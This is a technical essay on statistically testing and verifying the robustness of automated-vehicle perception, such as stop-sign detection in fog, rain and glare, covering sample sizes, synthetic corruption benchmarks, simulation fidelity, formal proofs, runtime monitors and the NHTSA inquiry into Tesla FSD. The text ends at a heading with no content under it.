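Testers can use more samples and allow some failures. With about 630 samples and up to 22 failures, a 95% detector still has at most a 5% chance of passing, while a 97% detector passes about 80% of the time. Testing the whole table this way would take about 1.1 million samples. Developers can reduce the number of samples needed by building a detector that is much better than the threshold.

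#### Video frames are not independent

A camera running at 30 frames a second records 59 frames of one sign in about two seconds. Suppose a detector fails on every frame of 10% of signs and succeeds on every frame of the rest. It would have a 90% chance of succeeding on all 59 frames of one randomly chosen sign, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding on all 59 frames if each showed a different sign.

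Testers should therefore count approaches to different signs and choose those signs at random from the ones the car could meet. Repeated approaches to the same sign are also related, as are many altered copies of one photograph. Wan and Wang had a similar problem because their 1,500 questions came from only 1,065 groups of related images. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly drew whole groups at random, keeping each group's questions together. Engineers could do the same by treating all the frames from one sign as a group.

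#### False passes across many cells

A 5% chance of a false pass matters more when there are many cells. If a detector is just below the threshold in 100 cells, it will pass in about five of them by luck. A manufacturer that releases the detector only if every cell passes is still protected, because the other 95 will almost certainly reveal the problem. But the five bad cells will stay approved if developers fix and retest the detector only in the cells that failed, or restrict the ODD to the cells that passed.

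Retesting a bad cell also gives it another chance to pass by chance. If nothing has improved, ten attempts with new samples give it about a 40% probability of passing at least once. Testers who want at most a 5% chance of any false pass across all 1,728 cells need 204 straight successes in each cell, or about 353,000 in total.

### The statistical tests in ISO/IEC's draft

DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a draft standard circulated for comment in December 2025, proposes statistical methods for testing neural networks. Organisations would have to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them. They would test each disturbance separately where possible and then test "meaningful combinations". The draft also requires each part of the domain to meet its own threshold, which fits the every-cell rule. The draft doesn't define a meaningful combination or set a sample size or confidence level.

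One of its tests limits how much performance can drop between normal and altered conditions. Another limits the share of test cases that fail. Neither test has a specified sample size, which makes a big difference to both. Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate and a laboratory tests 50 images. A network with a true failure rate of 8% would pass about 23% of the time, because it would fail on at most two of the images.

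According to the draft, testers usually measure a drop in performance with two separate datasets, one for normal and one for altered conditions. For direct tests such as the failure rate, they more often use paired data, in which each altered input has a normal version that differs only in the condition under test. But pairing can also make the estimate of a drop more precise. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 475 of 500 clear images and 450 of 500 foggy ones, a drop of 5 percentage points. If the two sets are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 8.3 points. If they show the same signs, and fog turns 30 successes into failures and 5 failures into successes, the interval narrows to between 2.7 and 7.3 points.

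The draft also mentions methods for very rare failures. Testers would need about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. Multilevel splitting reaches the failure in stages. A tester could generate 1,000 inputs, keep the 10% on which the detector is least confident, generate new inputs similar to those, and repeat. If each stage is ten times as rare as the previous one, six stages reach one in a million with about 6,000 inputs. This works only if falling confidence leads towards failure. The estimated failure rate also applies only to the inputs the generator produces, which may differ from those on the road.

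### Choosing where to spend a limited budget

Few manufacturers could collect half a million approaches to stop signs for every new version of a detector, so most have to choose which cells to test heavily and which to test lightly or not at all.

#### By exposure and harm

Sampling cells in proportion to how often the car meets them works well for estimating the total number of missed signs, but it leaves rare cells with very few samples. With 10,000 samples, a cell that accounts for 0.1% of driving gets about ten. Even if all ten succeed, the true success rate in that cell could be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level.

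Engineers can correct for this by estimating each cell's contribution to risk, which is its exposure multiplied by its failure rate and the harm each failure would cause. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of signs on clear days, which make up 90% of driving, and 30% on foggy nights, which make up 1%. Foggy nights would then produce over three times as many missed signs as clear days. The harm from each missed sign also depends on the traffic. Engineers don't know the failure rates at the start, so they need a small pilot test in each type of condition before they can divide the budget this way.

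#### By severity of the condition

Testers can also start with the most extreme levels, which is simple and fairly effective. Wan and Wang compared methods of choosing the first 25 joint tests for each question. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Choice of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
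| Highest strengths first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

Testing the highest strengths first did better than the best of 64 pairwise arrays, but it still missed about a third of the affected questions. A question that passed all 25 combinations of a full-strength image change with a full-strength text change still had a 14% chance of failing on another combination for one model, and an 11% chance for the other. This is partly because Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a level-3 typing error could change an important word that the level-4 version left intact. Real conditions can behave similarly, as with lidar in light rain, so a test programme should include some intermediate levels.

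#### By searching for failures

For the most effective order in the table, Wan and Wang ranked the joint conditions by how often the other three models had failed under them, using different images from those in the test. The advantage was greatest when very few tests were run. Ten tests in this order found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% when the highest strengths were tested first. Collecting the earlier results from scratch would have taken at least 327,000 model runs, so this approach makes sense mainly for developers who already have them, as companies that release a new version every few months usually do.

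If there are no earlier results, an algorithm can search for failures directly. A coarse grid can miss failures between its values, while a fine grid takes too much computing, as Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from the French PRISSMA project on approving automated vehicles. For example, the stop-sign table has glare at 0 and 30 degrees, so testing its combinations would miss a reflection that blinds the camera only at 15 degrees.

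One method tests random scenarios in a simulator, looks each time for a failure far from the other scenarios, and stores every result to build a map of where the system fails. It then looks for border cases, which are scenarios with both passing and failing neighbours, where a small change in conditions could change the result. In one example, almost a third of all scenarios were border cases, because a scenario has many neighbours when there are many dimensions (up to 728 with six dimensions). A neural network trained to predict the border was not reliable enough, so the method fits equations to the border instead. These equations take a lot of computing to find but are quick to use.

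A search is good at finding weaknesses but can't measure a success rate, because it selects samples for their difficulty. A detector might fail in half of the scenarios a search algorithm selects but only 1% of real ones. A search that finds no failures also isn't equivalent to 59 successes on random samples, since it may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

#### By sharing data between cells

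The simplest way to share data is to set the requirement for pairs of levels instead of single cells. Spreading 944 samples evenly over the stop-sign table gives every pair at least 59, with less than 1% of the 102,000 samples needed to test every cell. However, each result is then an average over the other four features. Suppose the detector misses 60% of signs when high rain, high fog and darkness coincide, and none otherwise. A third of the samples with high rain and high fog are dark, so the detector misses 20% of signs in that pair, which the test would almost certainly reveal. If it missed 60% in only one of the 1,728 cells, the pair's detection rate would fall by only about half a percentage point, which the test would probably not reveal.

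Arif and colleagues go further and predict results for untested cells. If changes act independently, a model that succeeds 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes should succeed 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Testing pairs of changes shows whether this assumption holds. Under the first two changes, the same model should succeed on about 720 of 1,000 images. If it succeeds on only 600, the shortfall is more than eight times the standard deviation expected from chance, so the changes interact.

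This product rule counts some errors twice, because each separate score includes mistakes the model also makes on unaltered images. One of the paper's models succeeded on 82.2% of unaltered driving images. If two changes had no effect on it, the rule would still predict a combined score of 0.822² = 67.6%. Engineers should first divide each score by the score on unaltered images, then multiply the results together, and finally multiply by the score on unaltered images.

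When changes interact, Arif and colleagues fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to the results from single changes and pairs. With three changes at six levels each, counting no change as a level, 91 of the 216 combinations have at most two changes, and the forest predicts results for the other 125. This reduced model runs by 58%. A rule that stopped each test once its results looked stable saved more runs on four of the five tasks, but it provides no confidence level.

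In the stop-sign table, only 109 of the 1,728 cells have at most two features away from their normal level. Testing each of these cells with 59 samples would take 6,431 samples. The forest would then have to predict the remaining 1,619 cells. Many of those have five or six adverse features, whereas Arif and colleagues checked combinations of at most four.

The forest's predictions are also too inaccurate to determine whether a cell meets a pass mark. In the region where all three changes were severe, the average prediction was off by up to 10.9 percentage points, so a cell with a predicted success rate of 96% could easily have a true rate below 95%. A random forest is also likely to overestimate success in the worst cells, because it averages the results it was trained on and can't predict a score lower than all of them. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of three-way tests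 improved the predictions. Testers can best use the forest to rank untested cells and examine the most doubtful ones next.

Engineers can combine these methods. For the stop-sign detector, they could run a few approaches in each cell of an array that covers every triple, search around any failures, and repair the detector. They could then choose perhaps 40 cells with the highest estimated risk and test 299 approaches in each, which takes 11,960 approaches instead of 517,000. These final samples must be new, because the engineers will have already adjusted the detector to the failures they found earlier. For every other cell, they should state in the safety case whether the claim is based on a few tests, a pooled average or a prediction.

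## Can altered images, simulation or proof stand in for real conditions?

Engineers have too few real images for most cells. The rewritten MLR2 needs 299 approaches to different signs in each cell, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Foggy Driving, a set of real fog photographs, has only 101 images. Engineers can't choose when fog occurs, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) notes that fewer cars and pedestrians are out in it, so each image contains less to detect. Existing recordings are also hard to assign to a cell because, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization* (2024) points out, their weather has a fixed severity that is often undocumented.

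When engineers lack data from real conditions, they can alter clear images, simulate the scene and the sensor, or prove mathematically that a network's answer stays correct over a range of conditions. All three methods replace the real condition with a model of it, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well the model matches reality.

Tests in real weather show how large an effect altered images or simulation must reproduce. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Performance fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. The clear images and the bad-weather images came from different datasets, so different cameras and streets may explain part of the drop. Some types of object also appear rarely, with only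 23 buses in the fog images and 22 trucks in the night images.

### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a standard test set made by applying fixed image transformations to ordinary images. The first influential one was ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They took test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and applied 15 transformations at five levels of severity:

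- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital effects: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each photograph therefore has 75 altered versions, all with the original label. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same transformations to object detection. It told developers not to train on them, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model performs under changes that were not in its training data.

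Newer benchmarks cover the sensors that cars use to locate objects in three dimensions. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C add 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar recordings from two driving datasets. *RoboFusion* (2024) attributes both benchmarks to a 2023 paper by Dong and colleagues. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses Robo3D, which has eight lidar corruptions, including fog, wet ground and interference from other lidars.

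Many of these tests alter one sensor at a time, although real fog affects the camera and the lidar together. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) therefore adds snow, fog and motion blur to both at the same severity. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six detectors that combine sensors and found that losing either a camera or part of the lidar's echoes did little harm, but losing both at once reduced performance substantially.

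Researchers often report one average over all severities, as *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) does for levels 1 to 5. In *MSC-Bench*, however, fog had almost no effect at levels 1 and 2 and a dramatic effect at level 3. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports a detector that lost less than 3 percentage points under the simulated weather in nuScenes-C, but an engineer would need the score at each level to know whether the detector meets a requirement in the worst fog.

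### What a severity level means

The severity levels in ImageNet-C are settings in a program, so "fog, level 3" doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) used level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. That choice is reasonable for comparing models, but it gives no reason to think that level 3 matches the fog in a particular ODD.

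Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, set severity more carefully, using a different method for different transformations. They set darkness by camera exposure. They set motion blur according to the distance between neighbouring heads, because a 10-pixel blur does more damage when heads are 15 pixels apart than when they are 100 apart. For artificial rain and snow, they kept contrast, brightness and colour saturation within ranges measured in photographs of real bad weather. They also reviewed altered training images to check that the marked heads were still visible. These checks make the images plausible, but they don't show that a model makes the same errors on them as it would in real rain.

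Road requirements need severity in physical units. *ResLPR* (2025) provides them for lidar by setting fog with an extinction coefficient, and rain and snow with a rate. Mohamed and Huang's program, Clear2Fog, starts from a visibility in metres and adds fog to a clear photograph in four steps:

1. A neural network estimates the distance *d* to whatever each pixel shows.
2. The program converts the visibility into the extinction coefficient β.
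3. It estimates the colour and brightness of the fog from the most distant parts of the picture.
4. It mixes each pixel with the fog colour and keeps a share exp(−β*d*) of the original.

The program applies the contrast law for real fog to each pixel of an image. For lidar, it calculates the weakened echo from the object and the echo from the fog, then keeps the stronger one.

Any error in the estimated distance changes how much fog the program adds. Suppose a stop sign is 80 metres away and visibility is 200 metres. If the network estimates 60 metres, the program leaves the sign 31% of its contrast instead of 21%, which makes the test too easy. Earlier programs often took their distances from lidar, so they could leave the far end of a street completely clear if it was beyond the lidar's range. Some also tinted the fog blue or green.

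Mohamed and Huang showed pairs of images to people, who preferred Clear2Fog's image to an established method's in 93% of 440 comparisons. This shows that Clear2Fog's images look more realistic, but not whether a detector responds to them as it would to real fog.

### Artificial weather compared with real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether models' performance in artificial weather predicts their performance in real conditions. They used many semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, all trained on a set of street images called Cityscapes. They tested the models on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C transformations and on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models, where 1 would mean that the scores moved together perfectly.

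| Artificial transformation | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted how models would rank in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness transformation makes pictures lighter rather than darker.

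Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion. The average doesn't justify this for a safety requirement, because a requirement sets a threshold, while a correlation only shows whether models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the other. If three models scored 80%, 70% and 60% in artificial fog and 50%, 40% and 30% in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial test would overestimate every model's score in real fog by 30 points.

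In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared detectors' scores under real and artificial conditions. They drove a car with a camera, a lidar and two radars around Beijing in winter and recorded fog, snow and glare. They also used several published programs to add artificial versions of these to clear recordings. The table gives the average precision, in percent, of detectors trained only on clear data at locating cars in three dimensions.

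| Sensor and condition | Real | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6 to 33.2 |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Arbe radar, fog | 9.0 | 28.6 |

(The camera rows leave out Robo3D. Its camera score is 38.8 in every condition, probably because Robo3D alters only lidar data.)

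Artificial fog was too easy for the camera and too hard for the lidar. Engineers therefore can't assume that artificial tests are harder than real conditions. Misalignment between the sensors was also much too severe in the artificial data. The lidar detector scored 40.2 on real recordings from bumpy roads and no more than 6.8 on the artificial ones.

Some of these differences probably come from the scenes rather than the weather. The lidar detector scored 58.2 in real moderate snow but at most 34.4 on the artificial data. Snow doesn't help a lidar find cars, so the real snowy scenes were probably easier. A fairer test would be to record the same parked cars in clear weather and in real fog, add artificial fog to the clear recording, and compare the two foggy versions.

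Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one. That margin is too wide for deciding whether a detector passes a requirement, because a detector that scored 0.90 in such a simulation could score as low as 0.69 in reality.

### Does passing one test predict performance on another?

A robust detector would ideally cope with conditions that nobody tested, but early evidence was discouraging. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes rarely carried over to natural differences, such as those between photographs collected in different ways (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*). Eric Mintun and colleagues suggested one reason in 2021. Developers had improved their ImageNet-C scores by training on altered images, but this worked best when the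 training alterations resembled those in the test, and much of the improvement disappeared on new transformations that looked different.

This matters when engineers fill an empty cell with artificial data. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. If the same program generates the rain for both training and testing, the detector may learn to ignore that program's streaks and still fail in real rain. The test images should at least come from a different program, and some should be real.

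Training on artificial fog can make a detector worse in real fog. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on Clear2Fog images and then on real foggy ones. With the default settings, these detectors did worse than detectors trained only on the real images. With ten times the learning rate, which controls how much each new example changes the network, they did better than the real-only detectors, but by at most 0.0117 in mean average precision.

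#### Large pretrained models

Many recent vision models start from networks trained on vast numbers of web images, including some with fog, blur and bad compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar images. They built a benchmark from six deliberately strange distortions, such as replacing parts of a picture with tiny photographs of similar colour, and tested 58 vision models. Many had similar scores on ImageNet-C but very different scores on the new benchmark. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, but the benchmark was difficult for many other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models from 2024.

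A model can meet a requirement for a listed dimension such as fog even if it has seen fog in training, because the requirement is only that it works in fog. Having seen the test conditions becomes a problem when developers use a high ImageNet-C score to claim that a model will also handle conditions missing from the list. *LAION-C* tests that claim better, but its distortions are so unlike anything on a road that the results are little evidence of how a car will perform.

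Large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness even to familiar conditions. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) measured how accurately models classified photographs before and after adding artificial snow. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, fell from 80.1% to 44.3%. DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, fell only from 84.5% to 67.2%. But CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, fell from 68.3% to 38.2%, almost as many points as ResNet-50. Models trained entirely on computer-generated images did worse still, with one version of ResNet-50 falling from 42.9% to 7.1%.

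Neither *MSC-Bench* nor *CrowdCC* found that scores on clear images reliably predicted performance on altered ones. Hasan and Peng also tested each of their 26 models in a compressed form that stores numbers as 8-bit integers, as small computers in cameras often do. Because compression made some models more robust and others less robust, engineers should test the version that will run in the car.

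### What a simulated sensor must reproduce

A simulator can create scenes that nobody has filmed, such as a half-hidden stop sign in fog at night, and it provides the true position of every object. It must also reproduce what the sensor would record. ISO's *Passenger cars — Simulation model classification* (2025), a draft standard, divides a sensor into parts that a model may need to represent. For a camera, they are:

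- the path of the light through the air, including weather
- the lens and its distortions
- the chip that turns light into numbers
- the digital processing, which may adjust the exposure
- the software that recognises objects

A simulation that leaves out part of how a sensor works can hide a failure. For example, a simulated camera with a fixed exposure would never produce the motion blur that can appear when a real camera lengthens its exposure in the dark. A lidar model also has to simulate the outgoing pulse and how different materials absorb or scatter it. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) acknowledges that its simulated lidar leaves out weather, random distance errors, missing returns and pulses that bounce off several surfaces, and warns that software trained or tested on such clean data can fail with a real sensor.

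ISO's draft defines fidelity as how accurately a model replicates the physical sensor, and states that the fidelity needed depends on the use. The simplest type it describes, an ideal model, reports the true position of every object in view and may include objects hidden behind others. This could be enough for testing how a car plans its route, but it can't test robustness, because its output contains no sensor errors. Other types use measured statistics or calculate the physics. The draft classifies models without rating how well they reproduce particular effects, so a model labelled "physical" may still simulate fog inaccurately.

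#### Checking fidelity

Developers often check a simulator by comparing its output with real recordings. *WeatherGen* (2025) uses a network trained on real lidar data to generate fog, snow and rain, and reports a closer match to real recordings than simulators based on physics alone. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of simulated lidar returns with recordings of real snow and rain. Object detectors trained on its simulated data performed about as well as those trained on real data.

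That is good evidence that the data are useful for training, but even crude data can be. Test data must make the detector fail as often as it does in real conditions. The most direct check is to rebuild real scenes in the simulator and see whether the detector fails on the same ones. Matching the overall failure rate isn't enough. If the detector finds the sign in 90% of both real and simulated scenes but the misses are unrelated, the simulation will predict only one in ten of the real misses.

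This limits how much real testing a simulator can replace. Suppose a detector finds the sign on 960 of 1,000 simulated foggy approaches. Engineers then film 100 real approaches and rebuild each one in the simulator. The detector succeeds on 96 of the rebuilt approaches but only 88 of the real ones, so the simulator overestimates success by about 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 88%. If 10 approaches succeeded only in simulation and 2 succeeded only in reality, the 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 81% to 95%. The 100 real approaches alone give a slightly narrower interval, about 82% to 94%, so the 1,000 simulated approaches added nothing to the estimate. They would help only if the simulator predicted the outcomes of individual approaches much better.

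### Proving that an answer doesn't change

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a network gives the right answer for every input in a defined set. The set has to be precise, so engineers describe a condition with a formula and a number, ε, for its strength. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze by mixing each pixel *x* with a haze colour *C*:

*x′* = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*.

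The image is clear at ε = 0 and a single flat colour at ε = 1. DeepCert uses testing or proof to look for the lowest ε at which a network misclassifies an image.

In the testing method, DeepCert starts at ε = 0.5, then tries a higher level if the network's answer is right and a lower one if it is wrong. It keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps. The proof method uses a solver called Marabou to check whether any ε between 0 and a limit *p* makes a wrong class score at least as high as the right one. If the solver shows that no such ε exists, the network is correct at every haze level up to *p*, including those nobody tested.

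Such a proof is possible because the formula is linear in ε and the network consists of simple steps. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Within any region of inputs where the same units are active, the output is a linear function of the input, which a solver can handle exactly. The number of regions grows very quickly with the size of the network, which makes large networks hard to verify.

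The two methods agreed on nearly every image. The exception was a picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The network classified it correctly in light haze, incorrectly at ε = 0.0723, correctly again at 0.18 and incorrectly again at 0.365. The testing method found only the error at 0.365, because it tested no lower levels after finding a correct answer at a middle one.

#### What the proof covers

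The proof applies only to the images that engineers check. DeepCert's proofs used 30 images for each of four small networks. To make a claim about new images, engineers have to combine proof with sampling. If they pick images of 59 different signs at random and prove that the network classifies each one correctly up to ε = 0.5, they can claim with 95% confidence that it would classify at least 95% of such images correctly throughout that range.

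It also applies only to haze that follows the formula, which gives every pixel the same amount of haze. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The formula is more realistic for a picture of a single sign, where everything is at about the same distance. In that case, ε can be converted into visibility if pixel values are proportional to light.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical curve for the stop-sign detector, in which mean average precision falls below MLR1's threshold of 0.90 when ε exceeds 0.5. They suggest that engineers can argue that the robustness requirement holds if the car will normally encounter ε values below 0.5.

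An ε of 0.5 leaves half the contrast. For a sign 80 metres away, that corresponds to fairly light fog, with a visibility of about 450 metres at the 2% threshold. If visibility were 200 metres, ε would be 0.79 at 80 metres and would fall to 0.5 only when the car was about 35 metres from the sign. A detector that worked only up to ε = 0.5 would therefore recognise the sign too late for the car to stop from 30 miles per hour on a wet road.

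Classifying signs correctly is also only part of the network's task. In DeepCert's tests, one class of speed-limit sign seemed almost unaffected by haze, because both of the best networks assigned a completely blank image to that class. This would count as robustness in a proof, although such a network might report speed-limit signs in empty fog. Engineers have to prove separately that the network doesn't report signs that aren't there and that its bounding boxes are in the right place.

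Network size is the main practical limit on proof. DeepCert's images were 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, whereas a high-definition frame has about 6.2 million. The networks used in the proofs were also the least accurate in the study. The two for speed signs classified 82% and 85% of clear images correctly, compared with about 98% and 99% for the best two, which DeepCert assessed only by testing. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that proof methods still don't scale to many of the networks used in industry.

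### Which claim each kind of evidence can support

Paterson and colleagues keep test results and proofs in separate branches of the safety argument because they depend on different assumptions. Engineers can also put evidence from altered images and evidence from simulation in separate branches.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What engineers must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | One detector tolerates a transformation better than another, or starts to fail near a certain level | The label is still correct, and the detector didn't train on the same program's output |
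| Simulation | Certain combinations are likely to cause failures, or the car responds safely to a given error | The simulated sensor reproduces the effects that matter, and rebuilt real scenes give similar results |
| Proof | The answer is right for these images at every level up to ε | The formula matches the real condition, and the network in the proof is the one in the car |
| Real tests | The detector meets the threshold in this cell | The samples are random, independent and measured in physical units |

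Only real tests, or a simulator checked against real tests in similar conditions, can show that a cell meets a threshold such as 95%. But a single convincing failure is reason enough to investigate, even if the artificial fog that produced it isn't perfect. Developers should confirm the problem with real images before spending much on a remedy, since artificial fog and misalignment were both far too harsh on the lidar in *S2R-Bench*.

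For the stop-sign detector, engineers could use altered images to find the visibility at which performance starts to fall, then use their limited days of real fog to test at visibilities above and below that point. If they collect enough real approaches down to 300 metres of visibility but only artificial ones between 200 and 300 metres, it is safer to set the ODD's limit at 300 metres and extend it once they have enough real approaches below that.

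## What happens outside the listed range, or when the list is incomplete?

An ODD may set its limit at 300 metres of visibility, but fog can thicken while the car is on the road. The car is then outside the tested range of a dimension that the engineers listed. Since they know what to measure, they can require the car to detect the change and respond. They can't write such a requirement for a condition that nobody thought of, such as festive lights wound around a stop sign, which could confuse the detector.

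### Writing the fallback requirement

A fallback is what the car does when it can no longer rely on a component. The rewritten MLR2 includes one, requiring the car to slow down or stop safely when conditions leave a listed range. But a tester couldn't check whether a car meets this requirement, because it doesn't specify how quickly the car must notice the change, how quickly it must respond or how slowly it must drive.

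The contrast law gives a starting point for the speed. When visibility is 300 metres, a stop sign 80 metres away keeps 35% of its contrast. In thicker fog, the distance at which the sign keeps 35% shrinks in proportion to the visibility. The table lists the highest speed from which the car could stop within that distance on a wet road, calculated using Vassilev and colleagues' formula with a one-second reaction time.

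| Visibility | Distance at which the sign keeps 35% of its contrast | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 80 m | 39 mph |
| 200 m | 53 m | 31 mph |
| 100 m | 27 m | 20 mph |
| 50 m | 13 m | 13 mph |

These speeds assume that the detector needs the same contrast at every distance. That assumption is probably cautious by day, because a nearer sign also looks larger, but it may not hold at night, when headlights brighten the fog. Engineers should also test the detector in thick fog at these shorter distances. Slowing down can also be dangerous on a fast road, where another driver could run into a car going 13 miles per hour, so the fallback there might have to be leaving the road at the next safe place.

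The car also needs time to slow down. Suppose it is travelling at 39 miles per hour when it enters a fog bank with 100-metre visibility. If it takes one second to notice and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 5 seconds and 72 metres to get down to 20 miles per hour. Over that stretch, it is going too fast to stop for a sign that it can't reliably recognise until it is 27 metres away. Every extra second of delay adds 17 metres. With illustrative figures, the requirement could read:

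> When visibility falls below 300 metres, the car shall detect this within 1 second on at least 95% of occasions, and shall reach the safe speed for the new visibility within 6 seconds of the fall. If the car cannot determine the visibility, it shall assume 50 metres.

### How a car can notice that conditions have changed

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether inputs are still within the range the component was tested for. The simplest kind measures the condition directly. For example, the car can calculate the glare angle in MLR2 from the time, its position and its heading, then use a light sensor to check whether cloud is blocking the sun. These measurements use the same units as the requirement and can still work when the camera doesn't. However, a sensor on the car may miss conditions farther away. A rain sensor measures water on the windscreen, but the spray hiding the sign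 may be 60 metres ahead.

Image-quality checks use the camera's own pictures. A monitor can count saturated pixels, measure blur or estimate fog from objects that should look alike. For instance, fog multiplies the difference in brightness between white lane markings and the road by exp(−β*d*) at distance *d*. If the difference at 30 metres is 77% of the difference at 10 metres, β is about 0.013 per metre and visibility is about 300 metres, which is at the limit. At 100 metres of visibility, the figure would be 46%.

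This monitor would classify worn paint in the distance as fog, and it would have nothing to measure on an unmarked road. The choice of quality measure also matters. In the Ingolstadt hall, a monitor that rejected images with low whole-image contrast would have accepted the foggy daylight images on which the detector performed poorly.

Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing each image with the training data. One simple version uses the numbers that the network calculates internally for each image. For each number *z*ᵢ, engineers record the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ over the training images. The monitor then calculates

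*D*² = Σ (*z*ᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ².

With 100 independent numbers that follow bell curves, familiar images score about 100 on average, and 5% of them score above 124. If fog shifts every number by half a standard deviation, the average rises to 125. A monitor with its threshold at 124 would flag only about half of the foggy images, and 5% of the familiar ones.

This kind of monitor might react to the festive lights, because nobody has to name a condition in advance. But the detector can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. A stop sign printed on an advertisement may look much like the signs in the training images, so the monitor could accept it while the car brakes for no reason.

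### Missed alarms and false alarms

At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame means three false alarms every two seconds. The monitor therefore has to combine several frames before it acts, which leaves less time to respond. Combining frames also helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when bad conditions are rare. Suppose visibility is below the limit for 1% of driving time, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad minutes but raises an alarm in 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 minutes, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If each alarm makes the car brake or beep, drivers will complain or stop paying attention, and the manufacturer will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would reduce false alarms but miss more bad conditions.

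Engineers can use the hazard to determine how many misses they can accept. In the earlier example, the chance of missing any one stop sign could be at most 0.0002. Suppose the car meets 1% of its signs in fog beyond the limit, the monitor misses the fog 10% of the time, and the detector then misses 40% of the signs. These failures alone would make the car miss

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.0004

of all signs, twice the tolerance. The monitor would have to catch 95% of such fog just to meet the limit, leaving no allowance for misses in clear weather.

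The calculation could still be too optimistic if the monitor and the detector share a camera, because the detector may do worst in the same fog that the monitor misses. If the detector missed 80% of signs in those cases, the total would double. Engineers should therefore test the two together and count each entry into fog, rather than each frame, as one sample. The 59-sample test for a single cell works here too.

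### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Monitors of this kind are the main subject of a US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires driver supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

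On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's new opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the problem more narrowly. The alleged defect is that Tesla's degradation detection system fails to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added this software to recognise such conditions.

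#### What NHTSA has found so far

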